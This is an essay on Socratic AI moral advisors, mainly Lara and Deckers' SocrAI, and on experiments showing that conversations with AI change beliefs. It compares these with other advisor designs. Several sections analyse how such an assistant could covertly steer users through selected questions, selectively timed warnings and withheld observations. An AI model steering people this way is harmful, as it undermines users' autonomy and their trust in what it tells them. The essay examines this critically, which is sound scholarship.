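# Socratic AI moral advisors and the evidence that conversations with AI change beliefs

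## What a moral advisor is, and how changes of belief are measured

An AI moral advisor is an AI system that helps a person make moral judgements, either by recommending an answer or by helping the person reason. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes a Socratic assistant, which questions the user's reasons and leaves the moral conclusion to the user. Such an assistant is appealing because it might help people think better without telling them what to think. Psychologists and political scientists have been running experiments in which people talk with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and then report what they believe. These conversations change beliefs, even belief in conspiracy theories, and even when they are short. This gives some reason to doubt that people questioned by a Socratic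 assistant would reach the same conclusions as they would by reasoning on their own.

A nurse discovers that a colleague signed for a safety check he never carried out. No patient was harmed. The colleague is also a friend, and he could lose his job if she reports him. Should she report him?

One kind of advisor tells the nurse to report her colleague. It may add reasons, but its verdict comes from the moral outlook its designers or training gave it. Another kind starts from the nurse's own values. She has already ranked patient safety above loyalty to friends, and loyalty above her own standing at work, and the program works out from this ranking that she should report him. If she had ranked loyalty highest, it might have recommended talking to him privately first. A Socratic assistant asks her questions instead of giving a verdict, such as why it matters to her that no one came to harm,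 whether she would think the same about a colleague she disliked, and what she means by loyalty. If she believes that the rules on safety checks bind everyone, but also that this lapse does not count, it points out the conflict and leaves her to resolve it.

### Improving a capacity, or producing a conclusion

Moral enhancement means deliberately making people morally better, by improving either their capacities or their conduct. Most philosophical writing on it concerns biomedical means, such as a drug that dampens aggression, but it also includes teaching and conversation. Forsberg and Douglas, in *Moral enhancement*, describe an attempt at it by its target (the feature of the person to be changed, such as empathy or a habit of violence), its means, and its metric (the scale on which the change counts as an improvement). The metric is hard to choose for a moral advisor, because someone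 might say the nurse has improved if she reports, or if she better understands what is at stake, whatever she then does. Rowlands (2018), in *What is Moral Enhancement?*, denies that the idea has any clear meaning, because "being moral" has none.

Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, distinguishes two kinds of moral enhancement. Direct enhancement aims to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is correct. Indirect enhancement aims to make people more reliable at reaching correct moral views, without specifying what those views are. The capacities Schaefer wants to improve include drawing valid inferences, understanding concepts clearly, and resisting biases such as favoring whatever confirms one's existing beliefs. For example, a program designed to get nurses to report lapses is direct, while one designed only to train them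 to notice contradictions in their own thinking is indirect, whether or not they then report lapses.

Schaefer's argument for indirect enhancement draws on John Stuart Mill. Enhancers are as fallible as everyone else, and a society that trains its members not to dissent loses its means of discovering its mistakes. Schaefer also thinks that reasoning one's way to a view is valuable in itself, whatever the view. He concedes that indirect enhancement cannot be completely neutral, because someone has to decide which ways of thinking are reliable, which is already a substantive question.

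Schaefer then considers an enhancer who wants people to be more altruistic and believes the best way to achieve this is to train them in certain kinds of reasoning. He counts this as direct enhancement because the enhancer chose those kinds of reasoning for the conclusions they lead to, even though training how people think looks indirect. This case is awkward for Socratic assistants because the enhancer's exercises could be word for word the same as those in an honest course in reasoning, and a user who saw only the exercises could not tell which they were getting.

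### The Socratic method

The method comes from Plato's dialogues. Someone proposes a view, Socrates asks questions that draw out the person's other beliefs, and the person revises the view because it conflicts with them. In the first book of Plato's *Republic* (in Shorey's 1930 translation), the first definition discussed is that justice means telling the truth and giving back what one has received. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad, and wants them returned. Everyone agrees that handing them over would be wrong, so the definition fails. Polemarchus then proposes that justice means helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates points out that people misjudge each other, so by this definition a just man would sometimes help the bad and injure the good. Polemarchus then redefines a friend as someone who both seems good and is good.

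Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, describes the basic form of a Socratic examination. A person asserts *p* and, when questioned further, grants *q*, *r* and *s*. Together these imply that *p* is false, so the four cannot all be true. Revision is only one possible outcome. Some people offer a new answer, some admit that they cannot put what they know into words, and a few leave angrily. Benson counts 21 characters whose claim to wisdom Socrates examines, and only seven of them come to accept that they are ignorant.

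In Plato's *Theaetetus* (in Fowler's 1921 translation), Socrates compares himself to a midwife, which was his mother's trade. He says he is "sterile in point of wisdom" himself, but he helps other people bring forth the ideas they already have in them, and then tests whether those ideas are genuine or mere images. The modesty of this comparison may appeal to designers of an assistant that gives no answers, but the midwives in the same passage can also bring on labour, ease it, and cause a miscarriage if they think that desirable.

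The method also has a logical gap, because a contradiction proves that at least one of the beliefs is false but not which one, as John Cooper points out in *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (Routledge Encyclopaedia of Philosophy, 1998). The nurse can stop believing that the rules bind everyone, or she can stop excusing her friend. Scholars disagree about whether Socrates thought he had refuted the original view or, as Benson holds, had only exposed an inconsistency. People in the dialogues tend to drop their original view, and the questioner has a lot of influence on that choice. Polemarchus ends up agreeing that it is never just to harm anyone, which is close to the opposite of where he began, and he gets there by saying yes to Socrates' suggestions at nearly every step. The conversation would read the same whether he discovered what he had half believed all along or Socrates led him there.

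### How a belief-change experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know how talking with an AI system affects people's views about the nurse. They ask each participant to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they are that she should report her colleague. They then randomly assign each person to discuss the case with the AI or to join a control group, which spends the same time on something else. Afterward, everyone gives the rating again. Many experiments add a follow-up measurement days, weeks or months later to see whether any change lasted.

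Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits the study doesn't measure. Any difference between them afterwards therefore comes from either the conversation or chance, and chance matters less as the groups get bigger. A study without a control group can only compare people's beliefs before and after the conversation, a design that Campbell and Stanley (1966) class as "pre-experimental". Asking the same people twice can also bias the results, since they may stick to their first answer to look consistent. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* still recommends asking twice, because the gain in precision is large and the bias is small or absent.

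The control group's task affects what the experiment can show. If its members chat with the same model about gardening, the comparison controls for the passage of time and the novelty of talking to a machine, but not for the effect of thinking about the nurse's problem. Ten minutes of thought might shift people's views on its own. To separate out that effect, researchers need a reflection task, in which people write down their own reasons or doubts without getting a response.

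The control group also accounts for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to the average on a second measurement, even without treatment. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton first described it in families, where very tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. Yu and Chen (2015) give a medical example in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*. People tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are worst, so many would feel better a little later even with a useless remedy.

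A made-up example, with the fluctuations exaggerated for easy arithmetic, shows how much this can matter. Suppose everyone's settled view about the nurse is 60, but on any given day each person is equally likely to answer 40 or 80. The researchers want people who feel strongly, so they admit only those who answered 80 and put 100 in each group. When the control group answers again, about half give 40 and half give 80, so their average drops from 80 to 60 though nobody has changed their mind.

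| | Before | Straight after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the AI about the nurse | 80 | 50 | 54 |
| Control group | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Gap between the groups | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The top row shows a fall of 30 points. Regression accounts for 20 of them and the conversation for the other 10, six of which remain at the follow-up. If the ratings stand for percentages of certainty, the effect is ten percentage points, which is different from ten percent because going from 60 to 50 is a drop of one sixth.

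Ten points on one questionnaire may be a lot and on another very little, so researchers often report Cohen's *d* as well. This is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. In the example the second ratings lie 20 points either side of each group's average, so the standard deviation is 20:

*d* = (60 − 50) / 20 = 0.5

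By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter a great deal even at a *d* of 0.1. For social psychology, Lovakov and Agadullina put small, medium and large effects at 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65, figures that appear in *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions*. Lakens also describes a more intuitive way to express an effect, as the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. That chance is 50 percent when there is no effect and about 64 percent when *d* is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, so the two groups still overlap heavily.

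The value of *d* depends on how much people's answers vary. If they had varied half as much, the same ten-point change would have produced a *d* of 1.0. The average change doesn't show how many people moved, since everybody moving by ten points gives the same result as a fifth of them moving by fifty while the rest stay put. Neither figure shows whether the change was for the better. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a fall in belief counts as progress because the theories are false, but there is no agreed answer about the nurse to check the ratings against.

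### Persuaded, deferring or steered

Two people whose ratings drop from 80 to 50 may have changed their minds in different ways. One heard a reason she had overlooked and now holds the new view because of it. She could explain the reason to somebody else, and she would keep the view even if she forgot where she had heard the reason. The other changed her rating because the AI seemed clever and seemed to doubt that the nurse should report.

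The second person is deferring, which means adopting a view because an advisor holds it rather than because of the reasons given. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions, and asks why relying on it seems worse than relying on the map. On Howell's account, whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains her belief. If advice prompts her to see the reason for herself, she is no longer deferring.

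Howell thinks deferring is sometimes acceptable. Young children have to do it, and anyone may have to in an emergency. He also finds some kinds of deference more troubling than others. He would worry little if the nurse took an expert's word on how dangerous a skipped check is. He would be somewhat more troubled if she let an advisor act as a "moral calculator" that weighs her own values for her, and more so if she could not tell which values it had weighed. He thinks the worst kind is adopting a new value on someone else's word.

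Steering means moving a person toward a particular conclusion, whether or not anyone intends it or the person notices. Experimenters or operators sometimes give the model an assigned target, a conclusion or direction to move people toward, but steering does not require one. Jon Rueda, a philosopher who works on Socratic assistants, raised the concern in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that people might start deferring to such systems and that the systems might nudge them.

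A Socratic assistant states no view for users to defer to, but it may still steer them through its choice of questions. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to report a friend for a lapse at work. The assistant could ask what would happen if the next patient were less lucky, and who would be responsible if she had kept quiet. Or it could ask what she owes a friend who has covered for her in the past, and whether one lapse is enough to judge a person by. All of these questions are fair, and she could honestly say afterwards that she had worked out the answer herself. Yet she might report him if asked the first pair of questions but not if asked the second.

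It is hard to say exactly when an assistant begins to steer people toward particular conclusions. If balanced questions led most people to the same answer, that might only mean that the better reasons support it. It is still unclear whether a Socratic manner prevents steering, and how anyone could tell.

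## The Socratic assistant proposed by Lara and Deckers

The idea of a Socratic assistant came out of a 2017 visit by Francisco Lara, a philosopher at the University of Granada, to Newcastle University, where Jan Deckers works. Lara and Deckers recall that they both saw serious problems with using biotechnology to enhance people but still thought people's moral skills needed improving.

Lara and Deckers keep the user in control by having the user propose the first solution to a moral problem and make the final decision. In between, the assistant questions the proposed solution in stages. They also want the assistant to start without any values, whether the designer's or the user's. They think advisors that apply a user's ranked values leave the user too passive and unlikely to question the ranking.

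The assistant proposed by Lara and Deckers is meant to help users reach moral judgements that have stood up to checks on their facts, logic and ethics. Unlike Plato's Socrates, it doesn't look for definitions of virtues or assume that people carry hidden truths from earlier lives. Lara and Deckers found forerunners in older teaching software. One program dealt with Dax Cowart, who suffered severe burns in an accident and insisted that his doctors stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. The program periodically asked users whether to let him die, then showed them material that might make them reconsider.

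### The six functions

The assistant's first job is to provide empirical support. Facts alone can't prove that something is morally wrong, but a false claim weakens a judgement that rests on it. When the assistant finds no evidence for a claim, it asks the user whether she knows that, and requires her to change the judgement.

To improve conceptual clarity, the assistant asks the user what she means by a word and whether she knows its other meanings. An argument about abortion, for example, may hold for one meaning of "person" and fail for another. The assistant would learn these meanings from dictionaries, records of how people use words, and experts in ethics. Lara and Deckers think the experts are especially important because words like "person", "death" and "guilt" already carry moral views.

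The function Lara and Deckers call understanding argumentative logic covers fallacies and inconsistent judgements. For example, someone might defend one action because it promotes everyone's happiness, and another because it respects a person, regardless of its effect on everyone's happiness. The assistant would ask for a higher principle that reconciles the two judgements.

Strict logic can still lead to foolish conclusions, so the assistant also tests whether the user's conclusions are ethically plausible. It tells her what the main ethical theories imply about her problem and alerts her if she strays far from common sense or the law. Lara and Deckers suggest questions such as "Do you know that this is not a common value?"

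The assistant would need sensors to make the user aware of her personal limitations. It would monitor how long she has slept, when she last ate, her hormone levels, and the heat and noise around her, and warn her when she was in a bad state to make an important decision.

Finally, the assistant gives advice on carrying out a decision. Lara and Deckers model this function on software that compares a patient's symptoms and history with medical databases and suggests a diagnosis and a treatment. Once the user has made a decision, the assistant would work out how it might affect other people and suggest how best to act on it.

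Some of the suggested questions could be asked at almost any point in the conversation. The assistant might ask "Why?" several times, or "Is this your last reason?", or "What about this other reason?"

### An illustration

The following conversation is invented. Marta's father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this year. He wants to stay in his house, but her brother wants him to move to a care home. Marta opens with her own solution, as the rules require. She thinks her father should stay, because it's his life and the falls were bad luck.

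The assistant begins with empirical support. It asks Marta whether she knows how often people of his age who have fallen twice fall again, and gives her a figure that worries her. It could have asked how people fare after moving into a care home against their wishes. The question about falls was more natural because Marta had made a claim about them. But the other question also bears on her decision, and evidence that people fare badly after such a move would have strengthened her original view.

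Marta then says that moving her father would mean abandoning him. For conceptual clarity, the assistant asks what she means by "abandon", and whether a daughter who visits every other day has abandoned anyone. Marta admits that she hasn't. Her brother's case rests on an equally vague word, "safe", which might mean that their father won't break a hip or that he feels secure among his own things. Asking about that word instead would have weakened her brother's case.

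Marta appeals to the principle that adults may take risks with their own lives. The assistant checks her logic by asking whether she contradicted this principle when she took away her father's car keys last winter, which she mentioned earlier. Marta feels caught, but her father's driving endangered other people, while living alone mostly endangers him. She has contradicted herself only if that difference doesn't matter, and whether it matters is a moral question. The assistant has already answered it by treating the car keys as a counterexample. If it had asked instead about her brother's mountain climbing, which she has never tried to stop, her principle would have seemed consistent with her behavior.

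The assistant then turns to ethical plausibility and tells her that most people would move a parent who keeps falling. But the most common view depends on who is asked. People of her father's age might disagree, as might people in the country where he grew up. The law might leave the decision to him as long as he understands the risk.

By now it is past eleven at night. Marta says that perhaps he should stay after all, and the assistant warns her that she slept only five hours last night and is in no state to decide. This warning comes from the function for personal limitations. It is accurate, but it was just as accurate twenty minutes earlier, when she was leaning toward the care home. Because the assistant gives it only now, it casts doubt on only one of her two inclinations.

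In the morning she decides on a trial month in a care home. The assistant then advises her on how to carry out the decision, including which homes have a room available and how to break the news. This advice could still affect her choice, because she can change her mind and may be less likely to if she has a detailed plan for the care home and none for getting help at home.

Marta had the first and the final word, and the assistant never told her what to do. But the two rules would have allowed a care-home company to choose every one of these questions on purpose.

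### SocrAI and the human teacher

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops the idea further and names the assistant SocrAI. His main argument for it is about autonomy. He takes autonomy to mean self-determination, whereas some philosophers take it to mean having alternatives, including the option of doing wrong. Self-determination requires a person to identify with the values behind her actions after thinking about them, and to have enough confidence and self-control to act on them. A drug that made her kinder could therefore reduce her autonomy even if she had agreed to take it, because it would change her without involving her reasoning.

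Lara argued that SocrAI should increase autonomy because it trains people to decide well without it, leaves much of the thinking to the user, and favors no moral outlook. It judges only whether the user's answers meet standards of good reasoning. For the technology, he looked to IBM's Project Debater, a system that debates with people, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. He noted that these techniques were designed to argue convincingly, and that designers would have to redirect them toward the assistant's purposes.

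Lara asks why anyone would need a machine when a human teacher could use the same method. He compares the machine with an imagined philosopher who speaks well, has access to the same databases and is committed to neutrality. The machine would process information faster, never tire, keep track of the user's sleep and meals, and be available at any hour in many languages. The philosopher would be better at conversation. In 2021 Lara described dialogue with virtual assistants as very slow and at times ineffective, but language models have since become fluent, so the philosopher's advantage has largely gone.

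Lara also expects the machine to be more neutral than a person, provided nobody manipulates it, because it lacks the biased emotions that evolution gave human beings. This part of the comparison is weak, because a language model learns from what people have written and can pick up their biases without having any emotions. Jon Rueda told Nautilus in 2023 that AI systems could reproduce human biases and even amplify them, but he was optimistic about SocrAI. He said that nobody had developed it commercially, but that some companies had approached Lara about it. He was more cautious about giving it to children, who are still developing their autonomy.

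Lara expects the assistant's questions to confuse people and often to make them give up beliefs, which can be unpleasant. He hopes users will accept this more readily from an assistant with no doctrine to teach, but concedes that only people who already see some value in examining their lives would be willing to use it.

### Autonomy and persuasion

People often know what is right and don't do it. Someone with strong emotions or a weak will might reach an excellent judgement with the assistant's help and then ignore it. Lara and Deckers accept that their assistant can't correct motives directly, but they write that it "can make us accept new values" by showing us the force of arguments that we would otherwise have missed. Virtual reality could help too, by making the effects of our actions on distant people more vivid.

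Lara and Deckers also predict that the assistant would persuade people better than a human could, because people trust machines according to how well they have performed and know that human advisors have weaknesses machines lack. They suggest that users would trust the assistant even more if its personality were like their own. They also expect it to be more persuasive than other AI advisors because it only helps users reach their own conclusions, so the decision is entirely theirs and they can take pride in it.

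Lara and Deckers believe both that their assistant would increase autonomy and that it would be unusually good at changing people's minds. The two beliefs are compatible if the assistant changes minds only by giving good reasons. But a machine's record, a familiar personality and pride in one's own decision don't make an argument better, and they would add as much persuasive force to a bad argument or to a one-sided selection of good ones.

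Another problem is that pride can hide the influence. A customer can allow for a salesman's wish to sell her a car, but Marta has no reason to do the same if she believes the decision was her own.

Lara applies a stricter standard when he discusses nudges. A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes one option more likely without ruling out the others, for example by putting apples where cafeteria customers will notice them. He objects to nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to push people toward a particular moral view, since these bypass reasoning. He also worries that AI could tailor nudges to each user in ways the user couldn't detect. SocrAI differs in an important way because its questions engage a person's reasoning. But Marta never saw the questions the assistant passed over, so she couldn't detect that kind of influence either.

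Lara removes one source of persuasion that he and Deckers had recommended. He says SocrAI should not imitate the user's emotions or attitudes, because people might come to depend on it or become easier for a malicious designer to manipulate. He also says it shouldn't look like a human or an animal. He keeps the appeal to trust and to the feeling that the decision is one's own. He also wants users to be able to pause the conversation and ask where information comes from and how authoritative the source is. Marta could then have checked the figure about falls, but she still wouldn't have learned about the figures on care homes.

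Lara would let the assistant discover its own tactics. SocrAI might learn, for example, that people become more precise if it follows their mistaken argument to the end instead of pointing out the mistake. Lara sees no problem with this, because the goal is only a better argument. Human teachers do it too, and it can work well. But the assistant would sometimes withhold what it had detected in order to get a result, so users couldn't assume that it was telling them everything relevant.

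These predictions about trust, pride and persuasion are conjectures about an assistant that nobody had built. Lara and Deckers support them with research on trust in automated systems, not with trials of Socratic questioning.

### Whether the checks can be free of values

Lara's case for neutrality depends on a distinction between procedural and substantive values. SocrAI would have only procedural values, which concern how to think, such as getting the facts right. It would have no substantive values, which concern what is right or good, such as the view that loyalty matters more than honesty.

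Checking facts comes closest to being neutral. If Marta wrongly says that her father's falls don't help predict what will happen, correcting her favors no moral view. Choosing which facts to bring up is harder, and Lara and Deckers' argument that computers can't be moral agents gives a reason to doubt that a machine can do it well. They describe Geoff, who enjoys eating mussels and finds unknown animals on a beach that look just like them. Whether he should cook them depends on what he notices about them, such as an attempt to communicate with him. Lara and Deckers doubt that any machine could have the sensitivity to notice what matters in such a case. Yet their assistant would have to decide which facts were worth asking about. They could limit it to checking facts that the user has already relied on, but then it couldn't ask "What about this other reason?"

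Demanding consistency also expresses a value. Lara and Deckers say that someone who denies that it is good to be consistent makes no logical error. Most people accept this value, so an assistant that demanded only consistency would be hard to fault. But Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to ask for an ultimate criterion behind all of a person's moral judgements. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and no master rule for ranking them. A utilitarian, who judges everything by its effect on overall well-being, could answer the assistant immediately, but a follower of Ross would have no ultimate criterion to offer. Asking for one therefore favors one family of ethical theories over another, which Lara and Deckers want the algorithms to prevent.

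Flagging uncommon values favors conventional ones, because people with common views never receive the flag. Lara and Deckers intend it only as a prompt to think more carefully, and the user is free to ignore it. But when they argue against letting machines make moral decisions for us, they point out that widespread nineteenth-century views about slavery and the role of women are no longer acceptable, and that moral progress requires dissent. In a society that accepted slavery, the assistant would have flagged an abolitionist's values but not a slaveholder's, although its checks on facts and logic might still have found faults in the slaveholder's views.

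Lara adds a function for cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help. The user would put on a virtual-reality headset and experience a situation from someone else's position. Lara's reason for including this function is less neutral than the ability itself may be, because he holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Someone who thinks she owes her father more than she owes a stranger might not accept that. In a footnote, Lara (2021) also wants SocrAI to follow the ancient Stoics and point out mistakes that come from an "excessively materialistic and self-centred outlook". Pointing these out would criticise what a person values, even if the assistant presented it as a point about reasoning.

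Lara also considers the opposite worry, that an assistant without substantive values would only make people better at arguing for whatever they like. He replies that accurate facts, precise concepts and consistency would rule out many of the most widely accepted moral positions. If so, the procedure is far from neutral about conclusions. This need not be a fault, since a mathematics teacher also favors right answers over wrong ones. But mathematicians largely agree on how to check a proof, whereas the checks on Marta's reasoning depended on which fact, word and comparison the assistant chose, and reasonable people could have chosen differently.

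Rueda told Nautilus that SocrAI "won't tell you what is good or wrong", but its questions may still imply it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, favor the Socratic model, but they point out that a pointed question can assert a moral claim, such as asking someone whether she is sure she wants the steak instead of the vegan pizza. They think such an assistant helps users grow only if users think through what it says. Users won't make that effort unless they consider its questions worth answering, so they need to respect it to some degree. But if they start to see it as a moral authority, they may stop thinking for themselves.

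Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose using several AI questioners, each with a distinct point of view from training in a different wisdom tradition. A user could then compare their questions to find out what each had left out. With a single questioner, she would need another way to do this. One way, implied by the work of the philosopher Philipp Koralus, is to test whether her judgement would survive a suitable range of further questions.

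## Other designs for a moral advisor

Marta, whose father keeps falling, would get very different help from the other advisors that philosophers have proposed.

| Design | What goes in | What the system does | What Marta gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that decides | Its designers' moral theory | Applies the theory to her father's case | An instruction to obey |
| Ranked values | Her own ranking of values from a list | Finds the option that best fits the ranking | A recommendation |
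| Ideal observer | Her principles, or a ready-made set such as Catholic ones | Gathers facts and compares the options | A recommendation, perhaps with alternatives in order |
| Personal model | Her past writing and decisions | Infers her values | Advice in line with those values |
| Several mentors | The texts of different wisdom traditions | Argues with her from several points of view | Competing arguments |
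| Opponent | Her position and her reasons for it | Builds an opposing position and defends it | A sustained challenge |

Most of these are only sketches, but researchers have built a prototype of the opponent.

### Machines that decide for people

Lara and Deckers use the term "exhaustive enhancement" for leaving moral decisions entirely to machines. Designers program a machine with a moral theory they consider valid, the machine works out what the theory requires, and people comply. A brain implant might control their actions directly, or a political system might punish anyone who disobeys the machine. Eric Dietrich makes the most extreme proposal. He thinks evolution has left humans unable to become very moral, and he wants us to build robots that are better than we are and then let ourselves die out.

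Lara and Deckers have five objections. The first is that people disagree about which ethical theory the machine should apply, and having several machines to choose from would make agreement even less likely. Surveys don't settle the matter. When researchers at MIT asked more than two million people how a driverless car should act in moral dilemmas, the answers varied significantly between cultures. The second objection is that designers make mistakes and hardware fails. A defender could reply that a morally superior machine would correct its own errors. Lara and Deckers answer with their third objection, that no machine can be a moral agent, because it would miss what Geoff might notice about his unfamiliar mussels. The fourth is that moral progress would stop if nobody could challenge the machine's values. The fifth is that morality would die out, because people would either follow the machine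 on blind faith or, if they were able to judge for themselves, lose that ability through lack of practice.

The third objection is much less convincing now than in 2019, when Lara and Deckers wrote that they knew of no computer more sensitive to people's moral interests than a deckchair. A current language model would easily notice that a mussel that talks is probably not a mussel. Philosophers can still dispute whether this is sensitivity or an imitation of it, but the last objection applies either way. Even if a machine had perfect moral judgement, people who had stopped judging for themselves couldn't tell. Volkman and Gabriels similarly argue that people can check the machine's answers only if they can still work out answers of their own.

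### Advice based on the user's own values

In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) propose an advisor that does not impose a single account of right action. The user ranks values from a broad list, and the advisor recommends whatever fits her ranking. Like the Socratic assistant, it also monitors her body and surroundings. They argue that this advisor would preserve the variety of people's values and increase their autonomy by helping them overcome their psychological limitations.

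Suppose Marta ranks her father's freedom first, his physical safety second and peace with her brother third. The advisor would probably tell her to let him stay at home. But she might be willing to give up a little of his freedom for a lot of safety, and a ranking doesn't show how much of one value she would trade for another. Her ranking also depends on which values are on the list. She might have put fairness between siblings first if it had been included, but it wouldn't have occurred to her to add it.

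Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, base their moral advisor on a theory by the philosopher Roderick Firth. Firth explained moral statements by how an ideal observer would react to them, for example with approval. This observer knows every nonmoral fact and can picture all of them at once. It is consistent, has no personal interests or passions, and is otherwise like a normal person. No human fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer.

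They make one large change to Firth's observer, which has a single standpoint for everyone. Their advisor works out what follows from each user's principles, so its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". In one of their examples, someone who cares about animals wants to eat out. The advisor finds nearby restaurants that serve only vegetarian food or meat from non-intensive farms and tells her where they are. She could have done this herself with enough time, but people in a hurry tend to choose by things like a restaurant's name or the color of its sign.

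Many people can't state their principles. The advisor could ask them what they consider right in various situations and derive rules from the answers, or they could pick a ready-made version of the advisor. Giubilini and Savulescu mention people who "just want to be good Catholics" but don't know which principles apply to a given problem. These people could use an advisor programmed with the help of a Catholic expert. Although they have asked for Catholic advice, Catholics disagree with each other about a good deal, so whoever picks the expert decides which version of Catholicism they get. Experts would also set limits for every version of the advisor, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the advisor would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is right.

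*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* builds on this proposal, which it describes as the foundational model, and sets out an approach that combines several language models.

#### Two objections and some replies

Lara and Deckers object that these advisors leave the user too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject the advice. She doesn't need to understand how it follows from her values, so if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes Sven Nyholm making a similar point about intelligence, that it is easier to act as if one had some special form of intelligence by using AI than to be truly enhanced by it.

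They also object that the user's values go unquestioned. She can change her ranking whenever she likes, but people are often reluctant to change their values, and probably more so when a machine they consider reliable has been giving them advice based on those values. Savulescu and Maslen concede that their advisor might encourage deference instead of "deeper reflection".

Defenders can fairly reply to the charge of passivity that much of what these advisors do is fact-finding, and that looking up a fact, such as which bin takes paper cups, doesn't make anyone a worse person. When the moral reasoning matters, the advisor could explain how it got from the ranking to the recommendation, which is easy for a language model. The user might skip the explanation, but she could also answer a Socratic assistant's questions without much thought.

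Giubilini and Savulescu answer the objection about unquestioned values by saying that the advice will sometimes shock the user. A committed utilitarian might learn that she ought to give half her income to charity. She could settle on a third, or decide that utilitarianism asks too much and give it up. Either way, she has to compare her principles with her judgements about a particular case and adjust one to fit the other, which philosophers call seeking reflective equilibrium. This reply works for people who resist the advice, but someone who defers to it will just donate the money, and someone whose principles match her intuitions will rarely be shocked.

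An advisor that did question people's values would need some basis for choosing which ones. Volkman and Gabriels see a dilemma. If the advisor only applies the user's existing values, it respects the variety of moral views but improves her very little. If it nudges her toward better values, it starts to resemble the machine that decides for people. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, accepts the risk of nudging. He considers Savulescu and Maslen's advisor too weak to guide behavior and proposes a machine that tries to persuade people with arguments from theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism.

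Giubilini and Savulescu are closer to Klincewicz than their restaurant example suggests. They don't believe morality is relative, and they describe an advisor that starts from the user's own values as "a practical first step towards non-relativism". It would suggest other values to the user and perhaps tell her what moral leaders had chosen in similar situations. Ideally, they write, it would be an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". So an advisor could start from Marta's values and still be meant to change them.

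#### A model of the user

Marta might not know her own values well enough to rank them. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggest inferring a person's values from what they have written. Their hypothetical iSAGE is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on texts that bear on one person's ethical views and decisions. Marta could consult this "digital ethical twin" whenever she had a choice to make. Even if she ignored its advice, she might learn something useful, for example that in ten years of messages she has nearly always let people take their own risks, except her father.

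But people write things they don't mean, and some of Marta's messages will be ones she sent her brother during an argument. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a further objection by Leuenberger, that personalized advisors leave less room for moral development than a general advisor that exposes a person to competing views, because they extrapolate cautiously from her existing commitments. The proposal allows for changing values, and iSAGE is supposed to complement a Socratic assistant, not replace it. Still, iSAGE could detect a change in Marta's values only after it showed in what she wrote or did, so if it steers her at all, it steers her toward values she used to hold.

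### Several mentors, or one opponent

Volkman and Gabriels prefer the Socratic assistant to designs that give recommendations, but they think it is too neutral. The real Socrates, they write, had views of his own and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose several AI questioners, called mentors, which might include virtual versions of Confucius and the Stoic Epictetus. The mentors would argue with the user and possibly with each other, and the transcript would be like a growing book, with the user as co-author and editor. Developers could add mentors one at a time. As evidence that the design is feasible, Volkman and Gabriels cite a version of GPT-3 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose output Dennett experts often mistook for his own writing.

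Volkman and Gabriels argue that moral understanding has grown through disagreement. Individual scientists favor their own hypotheses, and science relies on other scientists with different hypotheses to expose the bias. Volkman and Gabriels think ethics works the same way, so an advisor should reproduce the whole debate instead of trying to judge it from outside. They would judge a user as they judge a philosophy student, by how clear, cogent, profound and sensitive her contributions are, whatever she concludes. They expect the mentors to make moral decisions harder, and they admit that a discussion may end without an answer, which Marta might not welcome if the care home wants her decision by Friday.

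CONSIDER, a prototype built by Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, gives the user a single opponent. It is for disagreements over subjects such as abortion, immigration and war, where the two sides start from incompatible values and many people avoid the conversation because they could lose friends or damage their reputation. The design follows John Stuart Mill's three reasons for engaging with opposing views. The other side may be right. Even if it is wrong, its view may contain part of the truth. And if it is completely wrong, arguing with it still helps people understand their own view, which otherwise becomes "dead dogma". None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree.

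A user of CONSIDER first picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified. An AI agent asks her what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary that she can correct. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees with her, including that person's core values, non-negotiable commitments, and main reason for rejecting her view. A third agent then argues with her as this person and tries to find out whether they disagree about facts or about values. Afterward the system analyzes the transcript to list points of agreement and assess the user's "epistemic humility", which includes how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

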